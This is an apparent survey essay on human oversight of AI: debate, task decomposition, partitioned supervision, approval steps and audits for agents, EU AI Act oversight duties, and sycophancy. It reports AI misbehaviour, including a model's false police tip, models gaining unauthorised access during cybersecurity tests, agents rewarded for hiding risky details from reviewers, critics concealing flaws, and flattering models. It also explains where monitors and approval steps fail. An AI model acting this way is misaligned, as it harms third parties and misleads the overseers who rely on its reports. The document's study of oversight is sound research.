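*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who instead questioned a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would also have raised their accuracy, though not above 50%. The percentages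 are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly above 50%.

When models were the judges, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the study by Jain and colleagues, human fact-checkers read a short form of debate, with one argument for each side, and did no better than without help, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it.

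Comparing debate with an adviser that must defend the wrong answer half the time favours debate, since nobody would choose to rely on such an adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its own answer. In the debates, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge, always a weaker model and never a person, had to label the answer right or wrong. Its score averages its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so approving everything earns a poor score.

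| Strong model and judge | Task | Points the judge gained from debate | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
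| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that the critic said would make the program fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. Because the two conditions always occurred together, these five pairs can't show which one matters more.

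Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that gained. For labelling answers, this kind of debate worked much like a single critique, which takes less computation. Debate might still be worth the extra computation in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

Training a model to win debates could make its answers less accurate. When asked which word probably comes next in a document, a model may identify the likeliest word from thousands of slight cues that it can't put into an argument. If another word is easier to defend, rewarding the model for winning debates encourages it to choose that word instead, as Recchia and colleagues point out. The same could happen wherever recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning.

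### Splitting the task, or asking what it is not

Decomposition divides a task into parts small enough for a person to check. For example, an AI can summarise a long novel by summarising each chapter and then combining the chapter summaries. A person can check one chapter's summary against that chapter, or the final summary against the chapter summaries, without reading the whole book.

When a task is divided into parts, people who check each part separately can miss errors that involve more than one part. For example, a detective novel might be summarised chapter by chapter. In chapter 3 someone finds a glove on the stairs, and in chapter 20 the gardener has one bare hand. Each detail is too trivial for a fair summary of its chapter, but if both are left out, the summaries lose the solution to the murder. Whoever divides the work has to know what each part must preserve, which may require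 understanding the whole.

Some tasks can hardly be divided, because the answer depends on all the evidence at once. For example, a patient's symptoms may involve several organs, and no single doctor may know enough to confirm the AI's diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be able to rule out heart disease.

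Suppose every patient has a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or digestive system, and an AI names one of these four fields. For each patient, we ask one of the four specialists, chosen at random, whether the disease belongs to their field. A "yes" gives us the right answer, but a "no" rules out only that specialist's field, so it exposes an error only if the AI named that field.

When the AI is wrong, it has named one of three wrong fields. Because we picked the specialist at random, a "no" is equally likely to rule out any of the three, and it exposes the error one time in three. Each error we find therefore stands for three. If 300 patients get a "no" and the AI had named the ruled-out field for 20 of them, it probably made about 60 errors, which puts its accuracy at 80%. In general, with K fields,

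accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where q is the share of "no" cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out field. Here q = 280/300, and 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 0.80.

To match the precision of full diagnoses, we need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers, where A is the accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 fields and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues faced nearly the same conditions as the second case when a model sorted a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. They estimated its accuracy at 11% from partial labels, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and at 19% from full labels. On abstracts of medical papers, with more data and fewer categories, the two estimates were close, at 69% and 70%.

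Yin and colleagues used no real specialists and generated the "no" answers from known correct answers, so their tests confirm the arithmetic but do not show how well cardiologists can rule out heart disease. Specialists' mistakes would affect the estimate considerably. In our example, about 100 further patients would have got a "yes". If the specialists wrongly say "no" to five of these, and the AI had correctly named the field for four of them, each of those four counts as three errors and the estimate drops from 80% to 76%. A mistake that the specialist and the AI share raises the estimate. If a lung disease looks like heart disease to both, the cardiologist says "yes" and the AI's error counts as a success.

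The method also measures the AI's accuracy over many patients, not whether a particular diagnosis is right. It identifies only 20 of the 60 errors among the 300 patients. The accuracy estimate may be enough to decide whether a hospital should use the system, but it does little to protect the next patient from a wrong diagnosis.

### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

AI assistance can improve people's judgements and still leave them worse than the AI's own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

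The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One of the experiments shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

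A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference. Nearly all of these experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on many more tasks, so losses may now be more common. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, which is what most evaluators do, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that may be due to chance.

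*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) objects that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Participants typically judged about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which they then saw the right answers. Among experiments that showed AI explanations, those with this feedback tended to find a gain (0.30) and those without it a loss (0.31). No experiment directly compared people with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

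This is a good reason not to assume that the average loss applies in every case. A team that checks translations and hears from customers about the bad ones could learn which kinds of sentence the AI gets wrong. But feedback requires someone to know the right answers, and nobody knows them in the cases where people most need help.

### Taking the choice away from the person

If people are bad at deciding when to trust the AI, a fixed rule could decide instead. One kind of rule pools independent judgements from people and models. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), which used more than 2,000 written medical cases, mixed groups of physicians and language models did better than single physicians, single models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical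 diagnoses*, people and models made systematically different errors, which cancelled out.

Pooling therefore avoids the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found, at least in this case. But a rule that weights judgements by reliability will give people less weight as the AI improves. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 0.95 × 0.40 to 0.05 × 0.60, or about 13 to 1, so the best rule always follows the AI. Eight such people, judging independently, would all have to disagree with the AI to justify overruling it. People keep some influence if the rule can identify cases where the AI is much less reliable than usual.

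Jain and colleagues tested such a rule with human fact-checkers. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences and took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict where confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending them to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, although people were less accurate than the AI on the full set.

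The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Individuals scored 69.3% without help. The only help that significantly improved on this was showing them the AI's search results and quotations without its reasoning or verdict, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, it did no harm. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped people even more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

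Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence. Practice may explain part of this, because many of these people had probably taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate, so help that suits beginners can hinder more skilled people.

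About three quarters of the errors left at 91.3% accuracy (125 of roughly 167) were among the 1,638 sentences that the AI was confident about and nobody reviewed. Sending people only the cases where they are stronger uses their time well, but it means they don't see the AI's confident mistakes. If a system were confidently wrong about one important subject, people might never review any of its answers on that subject. A random audit would reveal the problem only if someone could recognise the errors.

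The rule also works only if people know where they are stronger. Jain and colleagues could find a good threshold because they had trusted labels for all 1,918 sentences, but they did not test it on a separate set. They expect such labels to become harder to get as AI improves, and without them people would have to choose the threshold by a judgement that nobody can check.

### Who judges the last step?

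Every method leaves people with a final judgement, such as whether a critique is correct, which debater won or whether the parts of a task cover the whole. If an AI decides instead, people have to judge whether that AI is reliable. The methods rely on this final judgement being easy enough for people to make, and the evidence supports that only for some tasks. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges could check an objection to a program by tracing what the program would do. But an objection to a 20-year plan for a city's water supply may be no easier to judge than the plan itself.

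The assisting model may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In those experiments, the critic and proposer were the same model, and the critic erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing objections. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so they took on its errors as well as its skill. Using a critic from another developer should help somewhat, but errors are also correlated across developers' models, as Kohli found with nine judges.

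People don't have to trust an AI critic if they can test what it reports. If it says that a particular input crashes a program, anyone can run the program on that input to check. This works even if the critic is unreliable or has been trained to mislead, because a false objection fails the test. But if the critic reports no problems, people have nothing to test, and they can't tell whether the program is sound or the critic missed or concealed a flaw.

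## What a human approval step can and cannot catch

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. At an approval step, the agent stops before an action and waits for a person's consent. For example, a programmer might see a request to run a command that deletes a folder, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The programmer has to judge whether the command should run, often while busy with other work.

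### Consent before the act

People can also oversee an agent by monitoring it as it works and stepping in if something looks wrong. If the person steps away, a monitored agent carries on, while an agent that needs approval waits. An audit examines the records of what an agent did, which is too late to prevent the first mistake but may prevent many later ones. Someone may also be able to stop the whole system, but this helps only once they know there is a reason to do so.

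*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correcting single outputs in real time, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report on one patient, and watching a system's results over days or weeks. An approval step deals with single actions. If an AI system that sorts job applications rejects slightly too many women, each rejection may look reasonable to the person approving it. Only a comparison across many applications would reveal the pattern.

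An approval step works only if the reviewer has information, competence, time, authority and a reason to refuse. For example, before letting an agent delete a folder, the reviewer has to see what the folder contains and whether a backup exists, understand what they see, and have a minute or so to look. Their employer must let them refuse even if that delays a launch, and they must care enough about the outcome to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

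A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands often has only a weak reason to refuse them, because the programmer also wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the overseer not benefit from the approval, which is hard to arrange when a programmer works alone.

### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful check takes 30 seconds. One reviewer can then check 120 actions an hour, a fifth of the total. Checking all of them this carefully would require five reviewers working without a break, or an agent running at a fifth of the speed.

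A single reviewer could instead glance at each of the 600 actions for six seconds, carefully check 120 chosen at random, or carefully check only the irreversible ones. Suppose 6 of the 600 actions are harmful and 60 are irreversible, including 2 of the harmful ones. Suppose also that a careful check catches 80% of harmful actions and a glance catches 20%.

| What the reviewer does | Time needed | Harmful actions caught, out of 6 | Irreversible harmful actions caught, out of 2 |
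|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at all 600 | 60 minutes | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Carefully checks a random 120 | 60 minutes | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Carefully checks the 60 irreversible ones | 30 minutes | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Glancing at every action catches slightly more harmful actions here than carefully checking a fifth of them, but only because a glance catches more than 16% of harmful actions, the share that sampling catches (a fifth of 80%). Sampling also lets the reviewer estimate how many of the unchecked actions are harmful. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer would check 4,800 actions and find about 38 harmful ones. Since careful checks catch 80% of harmful actions and the sample covers a fifth of all actions, they could estimate that the agent had taken about 240 harmful actions that week, and somebody could then decide whether to keep using it.

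Checking only the irreversible actions is the best of the three options in this example, and it leaves half an hour for sampling the others. But a person or program first has to sort the actions. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, while sending an email never is. If the sorting program mislabels one of the two harmful irreversible actions as reversible, the expected number of harmful actions caught falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Small reversible steps can also add up to something nobody can undo. An agent might change a price list in ten edits, each easy to reverse until customers start ordering at the wrong prices.

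Reviewers can also save time by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who sees 60 related edits at once can understand what they are for, which is difficult when the edits arrive one by one. This remains an approval step only if the changes wait for the reviewer before taking effect, whereas reviewing emails the agent has already sent is an audit.

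### How often people refuse

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions, as the default for many users.

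An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it was harmless. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

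Users refuse 3% of commands in ordinary work, which is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Combined with the 13.6% hit rate, it implies a d′ of about 0.8, so people could tell dangerous commands from safe ones somewhat better than chance. The result is loose because the two rates come from different groups, and users refuse some commands for reasons other than danger.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. By comparison, they refused 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). People may have been least helpful where the classifier failed, although six refusals are too few to conclude much from.

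Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't risking their own code, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would usually make people more careful. The article gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, but it evidently doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at one company using it included a block.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

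Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, in which case a break would help. But seeing 50 harmless prompts may also have made testers less willing to refuse, as seems to happen to factory inspectors during a shift, and a break might not undo that. Even the early rate of 17% is low, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough unless they also looked at each one differently.

### When approvals become training data

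Reviewers who can't examine everything rely on surface cues. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts). These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when an agent can produce the cue without the quality it normally indicates, for example by writing a clear plan and then doing something else.

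The same paper argues that careless approvals can make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often train and assess agents on signals such as whether users approve their work. A tired reviewer may approve a bad plan because its summary sounds confident, when an alert reviewer would have refused it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then sees fewer warning signs, approves faster, and supplies more of the same training data.

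Suppose an agent needs approval to delete 300 files, four of which have no backup. It can describe this as "remove old files to free up space", or it can list the four files. Alert reviewers refuse 90% of the time either way. Tired reviewers refuse 40% of the time when they see the list and 10% when they see the short description. Training on the alert reviewers' decisions favors neither description, but training on the tired reviewers' decisions rewards the agent for omitting the four files from its description, even if nobody intends this.

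Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and did not measure it in a deployed agent. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues dispute how realistic that training was. The size of the effect depends on how much a developer relies on users' approvals. Many developers now use feedback from AI models instead, which avoids tired reviewers but also removes people's chance to correct the system. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

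### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it filled out a form as someone who might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

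Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and three others, and concludes that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

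Anthropic could have stopped the test at any time during those ten weeks, but no one there had noticed the tip. Once Anthropic found it, it shut the process down. The spam filter limited the harm even though no one at the police department knew about the incident until Anthropic reported it.

An approval step before every form submission might have stopped the tip. A reviewer who read it could easily have seen that a language model knows nothing about a murder in Philadelphia. But a test on random web pages could produce many forms, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 newsletter sign-ups may approve the next form too. A technical block on submitting forms to real websites would not depend on a reviewer's attention. Anthropic has since added a validation step to this kind of test and turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably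 catches such actions.

Audits can miss things too, especially when the auditors search the wrong records. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three more serious incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

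Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. People can't do an audit of this size themselves. One person spending 30 seconds on each flagged transcript would need about 77,000 hours, or 38 years of full-time work, and 30 seconds isn't long enough to read most of them.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

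Many laws and policies rely on a human overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some emphasize an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and it lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong.

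Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the official. His survey predates today's agents, but the demand for evidence applies easily to them. A company that relies on approval prompts could measure how many dangerous commands its staff refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers.

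The EU's AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between developers and users of high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

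Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but kept this wording, as the consolidated text in *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. They generally do not apply to an ordinary coding agent unless somebody uses it for one of the high-risk purposes.

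The Act doesn't define the competence an overseer needs. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, require them to be able to do the task without AI, or limit how many decisions they may oversee in an hour. Article 26(3), quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. A court might still find that having one person review 600 decisions an hour is not effective oversight.

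This vagueness is reasonable, because checking a credit score takes different skills from checking a brain scan and no single test would suit both. But vague duties are easy to meet on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that a law can guarantee a person the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. It proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough either.

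For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that the second person may not just countersign the first one's decision. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 16%, compared with 40% if the second always trusts the first.

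### The case for keeping approval steps

An approval step makes a particular person responsible for an action. Someone who has to sign off on a payment may ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask, and a customer who loses money can ask that person for an explanation. Responsibility also gives reviewers a reason to refuse, which Anthropic's testers largely lacked. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they have the time and information to refuse sensibly. Otherwise the approval step mostly protects the company, as Green fears.

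Waiting for approval can prevent harm even if the reviewer isn't good at spotting errors. While a large bank transfer waits overnight, a colleague may notice that the account number is wrong, or an automatic check may finish. A timer could create the same delay, but it would release the transfer in the morning even if everyone had been too busy to look at it. With an approval step, an irreversible action doesn't go ahead until someone approves it.

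People also know things that the agent doesn't. An agent may correctly work out that a server is rarely busy and propose shutting it down on Friday, without knowing that the finance team needs it that evening for the annual accounts. Even a skilled reviewer couldn't find this problem by checking the command, but anyone who had heard about the finance team's plans at Monday's meeting would refuse the shutdown.

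Anthropic's figures on plans fit this explanation. Users refused 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans are easier to understand than single commands, and users know best what they want. The higher refusal rate suggests that people read plans, and that asking them to approve plans makes better use of what they know. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step in a plan, because many of these refusals probably concerned preferences rather than safety.

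Better designs might also keep reviewers' attention on the action, and Mitchell and colleagues collect several. A reviewer can record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of accepting or refusing one. Before a risky approval, the system can prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind it. Employers can schedule breaks, divide long tasks among several people, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still looking. Reviewers who know about the planted errors also have less reason to assume that the next prompt is harmless. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from earlier research and do not test how well they work with AI agents. They also warn that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

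Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is their reply to researchers who would call these precautions unnecessary because people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Users may well be adapting, but not always by reviewing more carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Adding more questions to each prompt could increase those numbers.

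That supports asking people rarely, and about things they are likely to know. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle all his own coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. Auto mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person reviews an action that the classifier wrongly allows only if someone decided in advance to check that kind of work. In the experiment, the classifier wrongly allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

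## Domains where the human verdict still decides

If a programmer rejects a coding agent's plan because she wanted a simpler website, the plan is wrong for her even if the agent made no mistake. But if she rejects a command because she thinks it would delete the wrong folder, she is right only if it would, and a classifier may be better than she is at noticing that.

### Accuracy and authority

There are two reasons to have a person judge: accuracy, when the person tells good outputs from bad ones better than anything else available, and authority, when the person's verdict is part of what makes the result right. The difference matters when a machine with an excellent record disagrees with the person. A hospital would do well to follow the machine on whether a scan shows a fracture, but the candidate the voters chose would still take office even if the machine named a better one.

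Greater accuracy can quickly stop being a reason to let people decide. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. About a year later, the best models had passed the experts. Margondai and colleagues still see human advantages in long tasks, unfamiliar problems and physical work, but say these have been shrinking. They want people to move from producing work to specifying and verifying it. That advice assumes people verify well, but in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, they mostly didn't.

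In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists three features that made mathematics easy for AI to learn: proofs can be checked objectively, they need no physical experiments, and a huge literature is available in digital form. These features are a guide to where AI will overtake human judges first. Nursing has much less of all three, so nurses may remain the more accurate judges for longer, though this doesn't imply that they always will.

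An AI system's greater accuracy does not remove a person's authority to decide. A legislature can take that authority away, and deception can make it meaningless, as when someone signs a contract after being lied to about it. People with authority can also judge badly. Patients have the final say on whether to have an operation, but many misunderstand the risks.

Five reasons for keeping a human verdict recur. The person may be the standard the output is judged by, the verdict may need legitimacy, the person may know something the AI doesn't, anyone may be able to see the result, or the aim may be for people to understand. The first two reasons rest on people's authority to decide, the next two on the accuracy of their judgment, and the last on both.

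### The person as the standard

Suppose an AI system designs a cushion for a wheelchair user. Sensors show that the pressure is perfectly even, but the user says the cushion hurts after an hour. The cushion is uncomfortable, and no better sensor could prove otherwise, because comfort is how the cushion feels. The same user may be a poor judge of whether the cushion will cause pressure sores, especially after a spinal injury that has removed feeling from the skin, so sensor readings should decide that question.

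Enjoyment works in much the same way. If a reader finds a novel dull, a model that predicted she would love it was wrong about her. But her enjoyment may depend on more than the text. Readers who were moved by a memoir may feel cheated when they learn that an AI invented the life it describes. They have lost something they cared about, and that loss would not have appeared in a test where they saw only the text.

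The standard is harder to identify when a person judges an experience one way as it happens and another way afterwards. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) describes a trial in which a random half of patients had the instrument left in place, without moving, for a short time at the end of the examination. These patients had extra, milder discomfort, yet they remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant than the other patients did. An AI system that designed examinations to earn good ratings afterwards would make them longer, while one that minimised discomfort from minute to minute would make them shorter. More data about the patients wouldn't show which is right, but a doctor could explain the choice beforehand and let each patient decide.

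Consent grants permission, while statements about comfort or enjoyment report how someone feels. A patient who says "go ahead" permits something that was forbidden a moment earlier. If she says "it hurts," she is describing a state that existed before she spoke, and she could be lying or confused.

### Conversations that please and mislead

Developers collect ratings from users partly because users know whether a conversation went well for them. Users can tell whether it was pleasant, but its quality also depends on whether the advice was sound and the facts were true. Users often ask an AI about things they don't know, so they may be unable to judge either.

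Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. They also found that in the human preference data developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

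In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried it before its general release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and released the update. The testers had no better measurement, but they were judging something that a user could hardly notice in one friendly conversation.

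Flattery can also change what people do afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

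The closest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that a conversation might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgements or on messages it had written for them, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

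Someone who sent a harsh message drafted by an AI and lost a friend over it has learned that the advice was bad. Someone who still believes a false story about their neighbours has no reason to change their mind, and would give the conversation the same high rating a month later. Asking users again after some time should therefore catch advice that visibly went wrong, but it will miss deception that users still believe. To catch that, a developer needs somebody to check a sample of the factual claims, and should ideally tell users the results before asking them to rate the conversation again. Users would still decide whether the conversation served them, but they would do so knowing what the check had found.

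### A prediction is not consent

If people's stated preferences are so easily swayed, an AI might do better by predicting what they would want after careful thought. The idea has some merit, because what people say they want depends on their mood, how the question is phrased and what they happen to know. A patient offered surgery late in the evening, for example, may refuse out of fear. Suppose an AI that has studied years of her decisions predicts that she would accept after a week's reflection, and that nine in ten such predictions have proved correct. If the point of asking her is to find out what is best by her own standards, the AI's prediction is a better measure of that than her answer tonight.

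But finding out is only one reason to ask her. A surgeon who operated because of the prediction would be cutting open a woman who had said no, which would be a serious wrong even if the prediction were correct and she was later glad of the result. Similarly, I may be certain that my neighbour would sell me his bicycle for $200, but I can't leave the money on his doorstep and take the bicycle, because he hasn't agreed to sell it.

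The prediction can still be useful to the patient. The doctor might tell her that many people who refuse on the first evening change their minds, and offer to come back the next day. But if the AI that makes the prediction also talks to her, it may persuade her to accept, and her acceptance will then count as another successful prediction. A record of nine correct predictions out of ten means much less if the AI influenced the outcomes.

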